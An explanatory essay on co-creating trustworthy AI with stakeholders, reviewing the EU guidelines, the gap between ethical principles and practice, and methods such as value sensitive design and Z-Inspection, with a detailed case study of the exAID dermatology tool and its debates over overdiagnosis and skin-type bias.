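# Co-creation of AI systems with stakeholders: turning trustworthy-AI principles into practice

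## What is the gap between principles and practice, and why is co-creation proposed to close it?

In AI development, co-creation means that developers and stakeholders jointly shape a system's purpose and construction. Many papers call this co-design. A stakeholder is anyone who builds or uses a system, answers for it or is affected by it. For a hospital tool, that includes the programmer, the physician, the management and the patient. Researchers propose co-creation to help developers put ethical principles into practice. Over the past decade, governments, companies and professional associations have published well over a hundred sets of ethical principles for AI. The sets have much in common, but a developer who has read them all still does not know what a particular system has to do.

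The best-documented attempts at co-creation come from medicine. Most concern decision support systems, software that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. The idea of co-creation goes back to Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, which wanted a say in the machines that employers were bringing into the workplace.

### The EU guidelines and their seven requirements

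Much of the European work on co-creation starts from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a committee that the Commission appointed, released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the sense of these guidelines, is AI that deserves reliance because it has three components: it is lawful, it is ethical, and it is robust, both technically and in its social environment. Below the components stand four principles, namely respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand what a system does and why). Below those stand seven requirements:

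- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and resilient, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data, look after its quality and control access to it.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions, know that they are dealing with AI, and know its limits.
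- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and relevant stakeholders take part throughout its life cycle.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and is environmentally sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

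The fairness requirement already contains a call to involve stakeholders. It leaves open which ones, at what point and with how much influence.

The expert group knew that the requirements were abstract. It attached an assessment list to the guidelines, invited organisations to try it between June and December 2019, and released a revised version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist developers can use to examine their own systems. The checklist can alert a team to something it has overlooked, but it also has to stay fairly general because it must serve the makers of both a stroke tool and a recruitment filter.

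### What transparency asks of a stroke tool

Suppose a team is building a decision support system that predicts how a stroke patient's condition will develop, so that a physician can choose a treatment in time. The team wants to meet the transparency requirement. In the Commission's summary, the data, the system and the business model should be transparent, explanations should suit the person receiving them, and people should know what the system can and cannot do.

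The team could provide transparency in several ways. It could publish its source code, or describe the patients whose records trained the model, including which groups are scarce. It could log every prediction so that an auditor can reconstruct it a year later, display a confidence figure beside each prediction, or list the patient's features that raised or lowered the estimate. It could also ask physicians to tell the family that software contributed to the decision. These measures require different resources and serve different people, and several are useless to a physician who has minutes to decide.

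The published guidelines do not narrow the choice much. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 sets of principles and found that transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them. The documents differed greatly on what developers should disclose. The items listed included the source code, the use of data, the evidence behind the system, its limitations, the people responsible for it, and even the investments in it.

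People who work with medical AI also differ in the kind of transparency they want. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) reviews research on AI in radiology and oncology. According to one paper it covers, clinicians often want a confidence level, a rationale and the factors specific to the case more than a full account of how the model works. In another, on cancer imaging, technical staff valued traceability and transparency most, while clinicians valued explainability most. In a population survey, many respondents wanted to know if a computer had predicted a future disease. If engineers alone decide what kind of transparency to build, they may well choose the kind they prefer.

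Principles are hard to put into practice for two reasons. The first is that a single principle can be read in many ways. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) uses a term from philosophy, "essentially contested concepts", to describe fairness and dignity. People dispute what these concepts mean rationally and in good faith, because they start from different political and moral beliefs. Jobin and colleagues found that fairness meant the absence of bias in some guidelines, and access to the technology, respect for diversity or the right to challenge a decision in others. For the stroke tool, each reading requires different work. The team might test whether the model errs more often for women than for men, price the tool so that small hospitals can afford it, or set up a procedure for families to contest a decision. Colleagues who all favour fairness may not discover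 that they disagree until they can fund only one of these.

Principles also conflict with one another. Developers who want to reduce bias need larger and more diverse datasets, as Jobin and colleagues point out, while respecting privacy means giving individuals more control over their data, including the power to withhold it. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the research network Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), adds that a more transparent model sometimes performs worse. The stroke team could therefore have to choose between a model whose reasoning a physician can follow and a model that is right more often. Medical ethicists have long dealt with such conflicts. In their dominant approach, principlism, practitioners specify and balance four principles case by case. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) applies to AI the conditions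 that principlism sets for any acceptable trade-off. These conditions constrain the decision, but somebody still has to make it because, in Mittelstadt's words, a "universally accepted hierarchy of principles to prioritise competing norms does not exist."

Better drafting would make the principles less vague but do little to resolve conflicts between them. If a guideline defined fairness and privacy precisely, the conflict between the two would be more obvious.

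### How researchers diagnosed the gap

Researchers identified the gap between principles and practice in 2019 and 2020, when guidelines were multiplying. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. None appeared in all of them. The documents also disagreed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out, and they left open who should settle conflicts. Jobin and colleagues concluded that technical expertise or top-down approaches could hardly close the gap between formulating a principle and implementing it. The documents came overwhelmingly from rich countries, and no African or South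 American country was represented in its own right, so even the agreement on principles may be narrower than it looks.

Mittelstadt asked why principles had worked fairly well in medicine and whether they would work as well in AI. He found four things that medicine has and AI development lacks. Physicians share the aim of protecting their patients' health and owe them a legal duty of loyalty, whereas a developer's company owes its main duty to shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history in which scandals led to specific rules, as the abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study led to American rules on research with human subjects. It uses tested methods to turn principles into daily conduct, through ethics committees, licensing boards and codes that the profession revises. It can also hold its members to account. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also have to balance their books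 and that private firms also develop drugs, but argues that they do so under strict regulation that protects patients, for which AI had no general equivalent.

Mittelstadt's account of translation explains why agreement on principles settles so little. Translating an abstract principle into requirements specific enough to guide design or testing is usually called operationalisation. A requirement states what a system or project must achieve, ideally with a way to check it. For the stroke tool, "transparency" might first become the norm that a physician should be able to judge whether to rely on a given prediction. That norm might then become the requirement that the screen show a confidence level and the three most influential factors. Other reasonable people would have chosen differently at both steps. Mittelstadt concludes that each step needs its own justification, and that broad support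 for the principle does not extend to the requirement derived from it.

Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) also argue, in *From What to How*, that the AI ethics debate had settled the "what" and neglected the "how", a framing that later authors adopted. They cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions, and they warn that vague principles leave room for "ethics bluewashing", or making a product look more ethical than it is. They still see value in principles, because a common framework gives people from different professions something to talk about, and co-design would be harder without it.

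More guidelines followed. An inventory by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, cited in *AI through the looking glass*, lists over 160, typically written for engineers or the organisations that employ them. Recent publications still describe a gap between principles and practice. Lopez-Ramos, Pluktaite and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine*, start from the observation that most frameworks offer little practical insight. RAi UK's white paper, which draws on earlier research programmes and an international workshop in April 2025, describes broad consensus on principles but persistent trouble translating them into daily operations, especially in regulated fields such as healthcare and law. Cano Abadía and Goisauf, who reviewed the literature and interviewed thirteen developers, clinicians and patient representatives, warn that high-level principles risk becoming ineffective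 without a specific context. These are informed judgements from people who work on the problem, but none of these sources measures how wide the gap is or whether it has narrowed since 2019.

Mittelstadt accepted that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to binding law with clear duties, and the European Union has since adopted its AI Act. RAi UK finds that existing toolkits often fall short of what legislation on that scale requires, and that translating regulation into the language of computer science introduces new ambiguities. A company that is legally required to be transparent, for example, still has to work out what that means for its product.

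Mittelstadt's comparison is also relevant to how far the medical cases generalize. When developers build a hospital tool with physicians, several of the things he found missing are partly in place: a patient whose interests come first, a profession with norms, and often an ethics committee. A team building a credit-scoring system has far less of this support, so a process that succeeds in a clinic might not succeed there.

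### Trust, trustworthiness and attitudes

Arguments for co-creation often appeal to trust, which is easily confused with trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system and those responsible for it merit that reliance. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) shows that users who overestimate a system may rely on it where it is unsafe, while those who underestimate it may leave a good tool unused. Developers should want calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual merits. Duenser and Douglas also argue that trust in technology has two objects, the product, which people rely on, and the supplier, whom they trust. This is their answer to some philosophers' objection that people can only rely on software, not trust it, because it cannot betray anyone. It is also why the definition of trustworthiness has to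 include the people behind the system.

Duenser and Douglas examined 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI. Of these, 108 linked trust to transparency and explainability, mostly on the assumption that explaining a system will "build trust". The evidence, where there was any, was mixed. Explanations made users more willing to trust AI in some studies, while transparency reduced trust in others. Even a clear rise in trust would not show that a system had become more trustworthy, because an explanation can persuade users even when it is wrong.

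A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the field where a system is used, such as a physician, a lawyer or an editor. An attitude is a person's evaluative stance towards a system, made up of beliefs, wishes and moral judgements. For example, a kidney specialist may believe that a tool misses rare infections, wish that it displayed laboratory values, and judge that the physician must remain responsible for the treatment. Beliefs can be checked against data, but wishes and moral judgements cannot, at least not in the same way, and philosophers and researchers dispute how much weight to give them.

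### The argument for co-creation

The case for co-creation rests on five premises. Four are mainly empirical, so evidence could support or undermine them. The fifth is moral.

The case for co-creation starts from the premise that a principle's meaning depends on the setting. Mittelstadt's account of translation implies this, and RAi UK reaches the same view from practice, where people still have to link principles to measurable factors case by case. The premise is partly conceptual, but it can also be tested by checking whether teams in different settings derive different requirements from the same principle. It is easy to overstate, since secure storage of personal records makes as much sense in an insurance company as in a hospital, and RAi UK itself calls for frameworks that would serve a whole sector. If such frameworks cover the routine matters, co-creation is needed only for the questions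 on which settings differ.

Co-creation is also proposed because people who work or live in the setting know things that developers do not. In *When performance is not enough*, Roller, Burchardt and colleagues (2023) built a model that predicts severe infections in kidney transplant patients, using a blood marker to define infection. The marker also rises with rheumatic disease and cancer, and after the transplant operation, so the team set a high threshold and left out the first two weeks after surgery. A programmer who had only the database could easily have trained the model to detect the after-effects of operations. Roller and colleagues conclude that neither computer scientists alone nor physicians and ethicists without technical expertise can answer the questions that arise in practice.

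Some evidence suggests that the same holds for values. Long, Novak and Walsh (2025), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, describe a project on a digital programme against stress at work. Its researchers first took five values from the literature: health and well-being, privacy, autonomy, accountability and identity. They then surveyed 170 employees of a Swiss insurance company, whose answers added three more, which the researchers called integrability, user-friendliness and digital independence. However, local knowledge is not always in a form that developers can use. In another study that Long and colleagues review, thirteen obstetrician-gynaecologists wanted AI to surpass human abilities but also to be explainable to them. They wanted a model with as many variables as possible but also thought that only humans should weigh certain circumstances. Asking them revealed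 the conflict between principles, which the developers still had to deal with.

The next premise is that changes cost less early in development. The evidence for this here is thin, though it is plausible. RAi UK finds that early commitment to an ethical framework is more likely to give good results than reacting later, but it gives no figures on cost. Early involvement also has a drawback, because people find it hard to judge a system that exists only as a plan. In practice, participation tends to start late. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which most participatory efforts began after developers had fixed the core architecture. Some of this delay is unavoidable for products that run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a few companies train at great expense. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community-based process can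 overcome the barriers of capital and scale at that level, and they focus on the systems that others build on top.

Advocates add that trust must be maintained after it is won. A model's data, the regulations around it and its users' habits all change, and RAi UK reports that many organisations deploy systems without a clear plan for evaluating them afterwards. If that is right, a single consultation before launch is not enough, and the people who took part need a way to report problems. But this premise supports co-creation only if trust is distinguished from trustworthiness, because participation may make people trust a system they helped create, whatever its quality. Jobin and colleagues found a few guidelines with a similar warning, that trust in AI may reduce scrutiny of its producers. Maintenance should therefore aim to keep trust in line with the system's performance.

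The moral premise is that people whose work or lives a system changes have a claim to be heard about it. Scandinavian unions argued this, and Elmqvist and colleagues describe the unions' position as a democratic right of workers to shape the tools that transform their labour. The claim does not depend on results. Even if a system designed by experts alone turned out just as accurate and popular, the nurses who had to work with it could still object that nobody had asked them. Someone who rejects the claim can still support co-creation for its usefulness, but would have to give it up if it proved useless.

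Who should be invited to co-create an AI system depends on the reason for involving stakeholders. If the reason is their knowledge, the people to invite are domain experts, who can explain what a blood value means, and patients, to the extent that they know things about living with a disease that nobody else does. If the reason is moral, the people to invite are those who bear the consequences, even if they have no special knowledge and may slow the project down. They also need to be able to influence decisions, because a claim to be heard is hard to honour in a meeting that cannot change anything. Projects that justify co-creation by patients' rights but invite only physicians have switched from the moral argument to the one about knowledge.

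Even if all five premises hold, they support the conclusion that developers should work out requirements with stakeholders, but they do not show that the requirements a group agrees on are the right ones. A group can overlook a problem or reach an agreement at the expense of someone who is absent. Mittelstadt's demand for a separate justification at each step applies to decisions made in a workshop as much as to those made by an engineer.

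### Five ways of doing it

Participatory design is the oldest of the methods now used for this purpose. It grew out of projects in the late 1970s in which researchers and Scandinavian trade unions responded to fears that computers would replace skilled work or reduce the skill it required. Its central practice is mutual learning, in which designers study how people work and workers learn what the technology could do. According to Elmqvist and colleagues, many of its techniques overlap with those of ordinary co-design, but its commitment to democracy and to strengthening the position of users as a group distinguishes it.

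Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design in the 1990s, disputing the idea that technology is value-neutral. Long and colleagues describe the method as a combination of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. The conceptual investigation identifies the values at stake and the likely conflicts between them, the empirical one establishes what stakeholders value and need, and the technical one examines how design features support or could support those values.

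Embedded ethics, a more recent label, places an ethicist inside the development team to raise and discuss problems as they occur. In Z-Inspection, an interdisciplinary team examines an AI system, or helps design one, against the EU guidelines; one team applied it to an early-stage tool for assessing skin lesions. Short workshops are the newest and least demanding of the five. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues developed theirs for a real stroke project because they judged that embedded ethics, value sensitive design and Z-Inspection are effective but demand too many resources to keep pace with the spread of AI. They give no cost estimates to support this judgement.

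| Approach | Who takes part | When | What comes out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | Workers or other users as a group, with designers and researchers | From the study of present practice onwards | Tools that users helped shape, and a say in how technology enters their work | Sustained engagement with a community |
| Value sensitive design | Designers, researchers and stakeholders | Throughout design | Values, turned into standards and then into design requirements | Three linked investigations; heavy, according to Lopez-Ramos and colleagues |
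| Embedded ethics | An ethicist in the development team, with developers and other stakeholders | Continuously during development | Advice and joint reflection on problems as they occur | An ethicist's time for the length of the project; heavy, according to Lopez-Ramos and colleagues |
| Z-Inspection | An interdisciplinary team | Mostly on an existing system, sometimes during design | An analysis of ethical issues and dilemmas against the EU guidelines | A team of specialists; heavy, according to Lopez-Ramos and colleagues |
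| Short workshops | In the stroke project, 20 staff members in five teams, with three facilitators | Months 8 and 9 of a 48-month project | Ranked ethical issues and draft requirements with measures | Two sessions of two hours per team, plus preparation and analysis |

The comparison is weakest on how much work each method takes. We can calculate that the stroke workshops took about 80 hours of participants' time in total, plus the facilitators' work before, between and after the sessions. Without comparable counts for the other methods, nobody can tell how much work a project saves by choosing the light method, or what it loses.

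The methods also differ more deeply in where they get their moral standards. In *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Bleher and Braun (2023) compare embedded ethics, value sensitive design and what they call ethically aligned approaches, which start from published principles and apply them through tools. They ask what each approach means by practice and by theory, and how it connects the two.

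In embedded ethics, theory is the ethicist's professional judgement, and practice is the particular engineering process and the problems that arise in it. Because the ethicist connects the two, the approach is sensitive to context, but the result also depends on who the ethicist is. Two ethicists could judge similar cases differently, and neither would have to give a reason in terms the other accepts. An ethicist could also steer the discussion, or a company pursuing profit could ignore the ethicist. Bleher and Braun note that proponents of the approach leave open how to tell whether an embedded ethicist has done a good job.

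Ethically aligned approaches have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They treat theory as a set of principles and practice as the design process, and use tools such as checklists to apply the principles to the design. This makes it clear which standards apply, but the tools give no reason for putting one principle above another. Bleher and Braun imagine a law that forces the provider of a shopping recommendation system to disclose its algorithm. The commercial damage might far outweigh the benefit to customers, and a principle of explicability gives no guidance on whether that is fair.

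Value sensitive design holds that every product already embodies values, so it locates theory in the design itself and connects it to practice through design requirements. Bleher and Braun credit it with the closest link between the two. They criticize it for lacking a reliable way to identify stakeholders and a standard for telling good values from bad ones once stakeholders have voiced them. If a group of managers sincerely values close surveillance of staff, designers using the method can record that value and translate it into a requirement.

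They propose reflecting on three things in any such process: the emotions of the people involved, which can reveal experiences of being disregarded; the theories that justify one principle over another; and governance, meaning the legal, political and organisational setting in which a decision has to hold. The analysis is based on a handful of texts describing the approaches, so it shows what the methods lack on paper, and a skilled team may make up for some of it. Still, the pattern applies to co-creation generally. Methods that begin with stakeholders need standards from elsewhere, while those that begin with principles need stakeholders and reasons for choosing one principle over another. Z-Inspection and the stroke workshops both try to combine the two approaches by letting participants raise problems and then comparing these with the EU guidelines. The comparison can reveal that a group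 has forgotten privacy, but it can't settle whether privacy matters more than accuracy, because the guidelines don't rank them.

Few studies have applied such methods to health AI. Long and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for studies from 2022 to January 2024 and found 819 publications, of which nine combined a specific AI application with elements of value sensitive design, whether or not they used the name. Six of the nine identified values, and only two went on to analyse the context and work on a prototype. Most dealt with values that concern the individual or the profession, such as trust and autonomy, and few with equity or the well-being of employees. Although value sensitive design is meant to carry values into design, the studies in this small sample often stopped at naming them, as the guidelines had.

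One of the nine illustrates the further step. Its researchers interviewed 17 patients, clinicians and designers about a model that predicts a patient's risk of death so that hospitals can offer timely conversations about end-of-life care. They looked for conflicts between these groups' interests and found five, including one over who should see the prediction. The design team then prioritized examining other ways to fit the tool into the clinic's work and making clear that the prediction served only to identify patients who might need such a conversation.

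## How does co-creation work while a system is still being designed?

Co-creation can begin before developers have decided who will use a system, as it did with exAID (Explainable AI in Dermatology). This component shows doctors why a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, classified a skin lesion as cancerous or harmless. Engineers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) had built a first prototype when experts from many other fields joined them to examine the design. The group followed the Z-Inspection process, as Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) describe in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*.

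### The Z-Inspection process

*Z-Inspection®* (Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general process for inspecting AI systems in many domains. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) summarises its three phases: the team sets up a framework for its work, assesses the system by identifying ethical, technical and legal issues, and then tries to resolve them and recommends how to maintain the system. In the assessment phase, according to *E-LENS* (2025), the team analyses scenarios of use, maps the issues it finds to ethical principles, and verifies them.

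A system still being designed has no users to observe, so the team has to imagine them through usage scenarios. In an early case, by contrast, inspectors could observe a system already in use. The software monitors calls to an emergency line and alerts the operator when the sounds suggest a cardiac arrest. The statistics showed better detection, but by watching people work with the software, the inspectors found that operators had little trust in it.

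A usage scenario describes a system in its setting, including its aim, the people involved, what they expect and fear, the technology and the circumstances. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the process was applied to a diabetes tool and includes the template used, which has eleven headings. Under "actors", the team records who designed the system, who authorised it, who will use it, and whom its output will affect directly or indirectly. Under other headings, the team records people's worries and conflicts, the results of clinical studies, any confidential parts that inspectors may not publish, and whether an ethics committee has already looked at the system.

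One technology can be used in several scenarios. A dermatologist might use exAID in a clinic, or someone worried about a mole might use it at home. A wrong answer has different consequences in each setting, so the experts and designers compare the possible uses and choose a primary one.

### Three workshops and eight phases

exAID works on top of an existing network that classifies images from a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin. It measures how far the network's internal patterns correspond to six features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks, irregular dots and globules, or a blue-whitish veil. From these measurements it generates a short text according to fixed rules, and it marks on the image where each feature appears. The engineers wanted to give dermatologists something like a colleague's second opinion, with reasons. They had not settled on a final group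 of users and had run no clinical trials.

Thirty-five experts, including physicians, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, policymakers and machine-learning engineers, took part in three workshops on Zoom. At the first workshop they asked whether anybody needed the system as its designers had presented it. They then had to agree on what terms meant, distinguishing early diagnosis from timely diagnosis and survival from mortality. They found that even "accuracy" meant little until someone specified for whom, for what purpose and under which assumptions. Dermatologists on the team also warned that an explanation built on six standard features might not mean the same thing to all their colleagues. Their profession has no uniformly accepted criteria for reading dermatoscope images, and many dermatologists learn the technique from weekend courses or books.

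The team worked through the usage scenarios in eight phases:

1. Define the boundaries of the system, including the sectors, institutions and legal territory that matter.
2. Identify the main stakeholders.
3. Establish the needs from several viewpoints. For exAID these were dermatology, evidence-based medicine, population health and the patient.
4. Treat the aim of the system as a claim that requires support.
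5. Review the literature and build a base of evidence.
6. Consider situations of use and look for similar technologies. One ethicist compared melanoma detection with predictive genetic testing, where counsellors help patients to understand a risk and to decide whether they want to know it.
7. Measure the risk of harm from different viewpoints.
8. Consider ethical and legal aspects.

After the discussions in the full team, groups of three to five experts worked in parallel, keeping their work separate to avoid influencing one another's judgement. The team then merged the results in a general meeting, identified the tensions between them, and related its findings to the EU requirements.

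### The dispute over overdiagnosis

Whatever instruments they use, dermatologists must decide whether to cut out a suspicious mole. The dermatologists on the team explained that doctors tend to remove such moles because they often cannot rule out cancer by looking, and many fear a lawsuit if they miss one. One analysis they cited found that doctors perform roughly 6 to 22 excisions for every case they find of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. The dermatologists would have welcomed a tool that reduced this number, but they considered the harm of an excision fairly minor because the cut is usually small and needs no general anaesthetic. They worried more about delay, because an untreated melanoma may spread to other organs.

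The experts in evidence-based medicine, which ties treatment to systematic research on its effects, feared overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis means correctly diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the patient. The patient gains nothing from the operation and now has a cancer diagnosis. An Australian study the experts cited estimated that 54% of melanomas in women and 58% in men were overdiagnosed in 2012. Doctors have no reliable marker to tell them, before they remove a melanoma, whether it is harmless.

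Overdiagnosis also makes treatment look better than it is. Suppose ten people have dangerous melanomas and five of them die, so survival is 50%. If doctors also find and remove ten harmless melanomas, 15 of 20 patients survive, and survival rises to 75% even though the same five people die. The experts therefore wanted to judge detection by mortality, the number of deaths in the population, and regarded survival rates as invalid for this purpose.

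Three team members spoke for patients. One was a journalist who writes about AI and had his skin checked for his research. The three wanted results in everyday language, a reason for any suggested biopsy, copies they could take to another doctor, and a person to talk to. The patient representative also objected to the dermatologists' estimate of harm, arguing that only the patient can judge whether a harm is small.

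The team's final list contains five arguments. The first is that melanoma varies greatly, that doctors cannot reliably predict its course, and that some melanomas may never spread. Nobody recorded an objection to this argument, but the other four met with opposition.

| Argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists: an excision does little harm. | Evidence-based medicine: treatment does harm, and the harm has to count. |
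| Patient representative: people should learn about the consequences of screening and treatment before they choose. | Evidence-based medicine and population health: nobody should offer screening until good trials show that it does more good than harm. The way doctors present the offer also shapes the choice. |
| Dermatologists: early detection is critical, because the risk of spread grows with time. | Evidence-based medicine: some patients survive a localised melanoma without treatment, so early diagnosis does not necessarily improve their outlook. |
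| Dermatologists and AI engineer: more sensitive screening would prevent some cancers from spreading, which outweighs a small excision for other patients. | Evidence-based medicine: without good evidence that screening reduces illness or death, the duty to do no harm weighs against it. Patient representative: a clinician cannot judge what a small harm is. |

Part of this dispute is factual, because a trial could show whether screening for melanoma reduces deaths. One of the team's experts had co-authored a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of the research, which found no good evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. The dermatologists could still be right, since missing evidence of a benefit does not prove that there is none. But a trial could not determine whether a small chance of avoiding death is worth a scar, a fright and a cancer diagnosis. Patients might disagree with doctors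 about that, and with each other.

The composition of the team mattered. The engineers had not addressed overdiagnosis in their prototype. If they had consulted only dermatologists, the obvious experts for a dermatology tool, they would have heard about unnecessary excisions but might well have concluded that these do little harm.

### Treating the aim as a claim

The team recorded the conflict using a framework called "claims, arguments and evidence", which auditors use to check assertions about existing systems. A claim is an assertion to be evaluated, evidence is the basis for it, and an argument links the evidence to the claim. For exAID, the team treated the aim of the future system as the claim.

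Suppose the claim is that exAID will benefit patients by helping doctors find melanomas earlier. A dermatologist could cite as evidence that 99% of patients with a localised melanoma are alive after five years, compared with 27% of those whose cancer has spread to distant organs. The dermatologist would argue that earlier detection moves patients from the group with poor survival to the group with good survival. An expert in evidence-based medicine can accept both percentages and still reject this argument, because harmless melanomas raise the localised group's survival rate whether or not treatment helps anyone. Separating the claim, evidence and argument shows that the two experts disagree about what the figures prove, and that mortality data would be more direct evidence.

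The record can also inform later design work. An engineer who makes the software more sensitive can see that some of the experts would regard the extra detections as a harm. But the framework has no rule for deciding who is right. The team proposed to document each tension and, if possible, settle it through a trade-off in later design stages. Experts may not be able to resolve such a disagreement.

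### Comparing two kinds of error

The team also proposed a test for whether an AI system does more harm than current practice. It counts the melanomas that doctors or software miss (false negatives) and the harmless lesions they mistake for melanoma (false positives), using laboratory examination of the tissue to establish the correct diagnosis. The AI passes if it produces fewer errors of both kinds than current practice and fails if it produces more of both. If it reduces one kind and increases the other, the result depends on how serious the errors are. For example, a false alarm that leads to brain surgery is worse than one that leads to the removal of a mole.

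An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Of 1,000 lesions, 50 are melanomas and 950 are benign.

| Invented example | Current practice | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Benign lesions removed | 400 of 950 (42%) | 460 of 950 (48%) |
| All removals per melanoma found | 9.9 | 10.8 |

The AI misses fewer melanomas but causes more false alarms, so the test doesn't settle whether it is better overall. With the AI, doctors find two more melanomas but remove 60 more benign lesions, or 30 for each extra melanoma. The average in the bottom row doesn't show this trade-off, because it barely rises and stays well within the range of 6 to 22 that the dermatologists cited.

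If half of the extra melanomas would never have caused harm, finding each dangerous one takes 60 extra removals instead of 30, and one more patient is diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. A dermatologist may consider 60 small scars acceptable for a chance of saving a life, but a sceptic will ask whether finding the dangerous melanoma earlier would have saved that life.

The experts in evidence-based medicine wanted accuracy reports to separate harmful from harmless conditions. But laboratory examination can identify a melanoma without reliably showing whether it would have spread. The comparison therefore counts every missed melanoma as an error, including those that patients would have been better off not knowing about. Researchers can currently separate harmful from harmless melanomas in their accuracy figures only by estimating how many are harmless.

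The result also depends on who uses the tool. In the invented clinic, about one in 11 of the lesions that doctors remove with the AI's help is a melanoma. If people at home used the same software with the same error rates, and only 5 in 1,000 of their lesions were melanomas, about one alarm in 100 would be correct. The team raised this problem when it discussed self-screening, and added that software would probably be less precise among such users anyway. It suggested that the AI should perhaps support a general practitioner or dermatologist rather than replace them.

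*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022) gives real figures for a similar comparison. Of 61 lesions with a laboratory diagnosis, six were melanomas. The app and the dermatologists each flagged five of the six. Of the other 55 lesions, the app flagged 22 and the dermatologists flagged 4. When the dermatologists knew the AI scores, they flagged 7 of the 55 and still only five of the melanomas. Six melanomas are too few to compare detection rates, but the difference in false alarms is large. The exAID team's four outcomes also leave out a tie like this one, although a tool that finds no more melanomas and raises far more false alarms is plainly worse on these two measures taken together.

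### Training images of lighter skin

The public image collections used for the prototype contained no images of darker skin, so the tool was suitable only for Fitzpatrick types I to III, the lighter half of a six-step scale of skin types. The collections also lacked images of moles on nails, on the genitals and in the mouth, and the engineers' dataset left out skin with tattoos or scars.

Gaps like these usually count as unfair bias. The team mentioned a well-known case in which a commercial program gave Black and white patients the same score even though the Black patients were considerably sicker. But it also considered an argument that exAID was different. Melanoma is 20 to 30 times rarer among Black people than among white people, so the two groups do not need the same resources for detecting it. If fairness means providing resources in proportion to need, a tool's bias toward lighter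 skin could make it fair.

The population health experts instead wanted the project to have a distinct aim of reducing underdiagnosis in people of colour. Melanoma is more likely to be fatal for these patients, largely because doctors diagnose it later. Part of the difference in incidence may also come from overdiagnosis of white patients with better access to doctors, since overdiagnosis is most common among rich and highly educated people.

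The team left the question open. Unequal need has some relevance when developers decide where to begin, but it doesn't justify using the tool on patients with dark skin, for whom nobody has tested it. The team was firmer that developers would have to tell patients clearly about this limitation, or recalibrate the tool for specific populations before distributing it.

### A new aim and an incomplete mapping

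During the workshops, DFKI redefined the main aim of exAID, which was originally to explain a melanoma classifier's decisions in terms that dermatologists understand. Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues report the change but do not compare the two versions. In their later discussion of law and ethics, they describe a tool that helps clinicians decide whether a lesion requires next steps. This is closer to the question dermatologists face, and the answer can be that none are needed. The new wording does not resolve the dispute about overdiagnosis, because doctors still have to decide how much suspicion justifies an excision.

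The team then related its concerns to the EU requirements. Under transparency, it noted that patients cannot give truly informed consent if nobody can explain the decision that affects them. Under fairness, it called for checks on how the software performs for different races and genders. Under human oversight, it warned that clinicians who come to see the software as highly accurate may stop deciding for themselves. Under privacy, it pointed to the consent and impact assessment that European data protection law requires. Under accountability, it noted that an injured patient would struggle to prove who or what had caused the harm.

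The discussion has headings for these five of the seven requirements, but not for technical robustness and safety or for societal and environmental well-being. Overdiagnosis, the most important disagreement in the project, would fit under either missing heading and does not come up under the other five, so a reader who looked only at the mapping would miss it.

### What the study measured and how others cite it

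The evidence supports the conclusion that the workshops brought out problems the engineers had not addressed, but not the abstract's stronger claim that the method "ensures trustworthiness" in early design. The work stopped before the team had carried out its plans to create a new design, validate it, test a prototype and monitor the system in use. No patient groups took part, which the team acknowledged as a limitation. Nobody measured an outcome, such as the number of unnecessary excisions or how well doctors used the explanations, or compared the project with one run in the ordinary way. The engineers and experts wrote the report together, so they were assessing their own collaboration.

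The survey *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) describes a later version of exAID. This version grades the evidence for each feature as absent, moderate or strong. It also shows researchers where the network locates a feature across a whole dataset, which can reveal systematic errors. Both functions are useful for checking a model, but they do not answer the question raised at the workshop about which melanomas doctors should look for.

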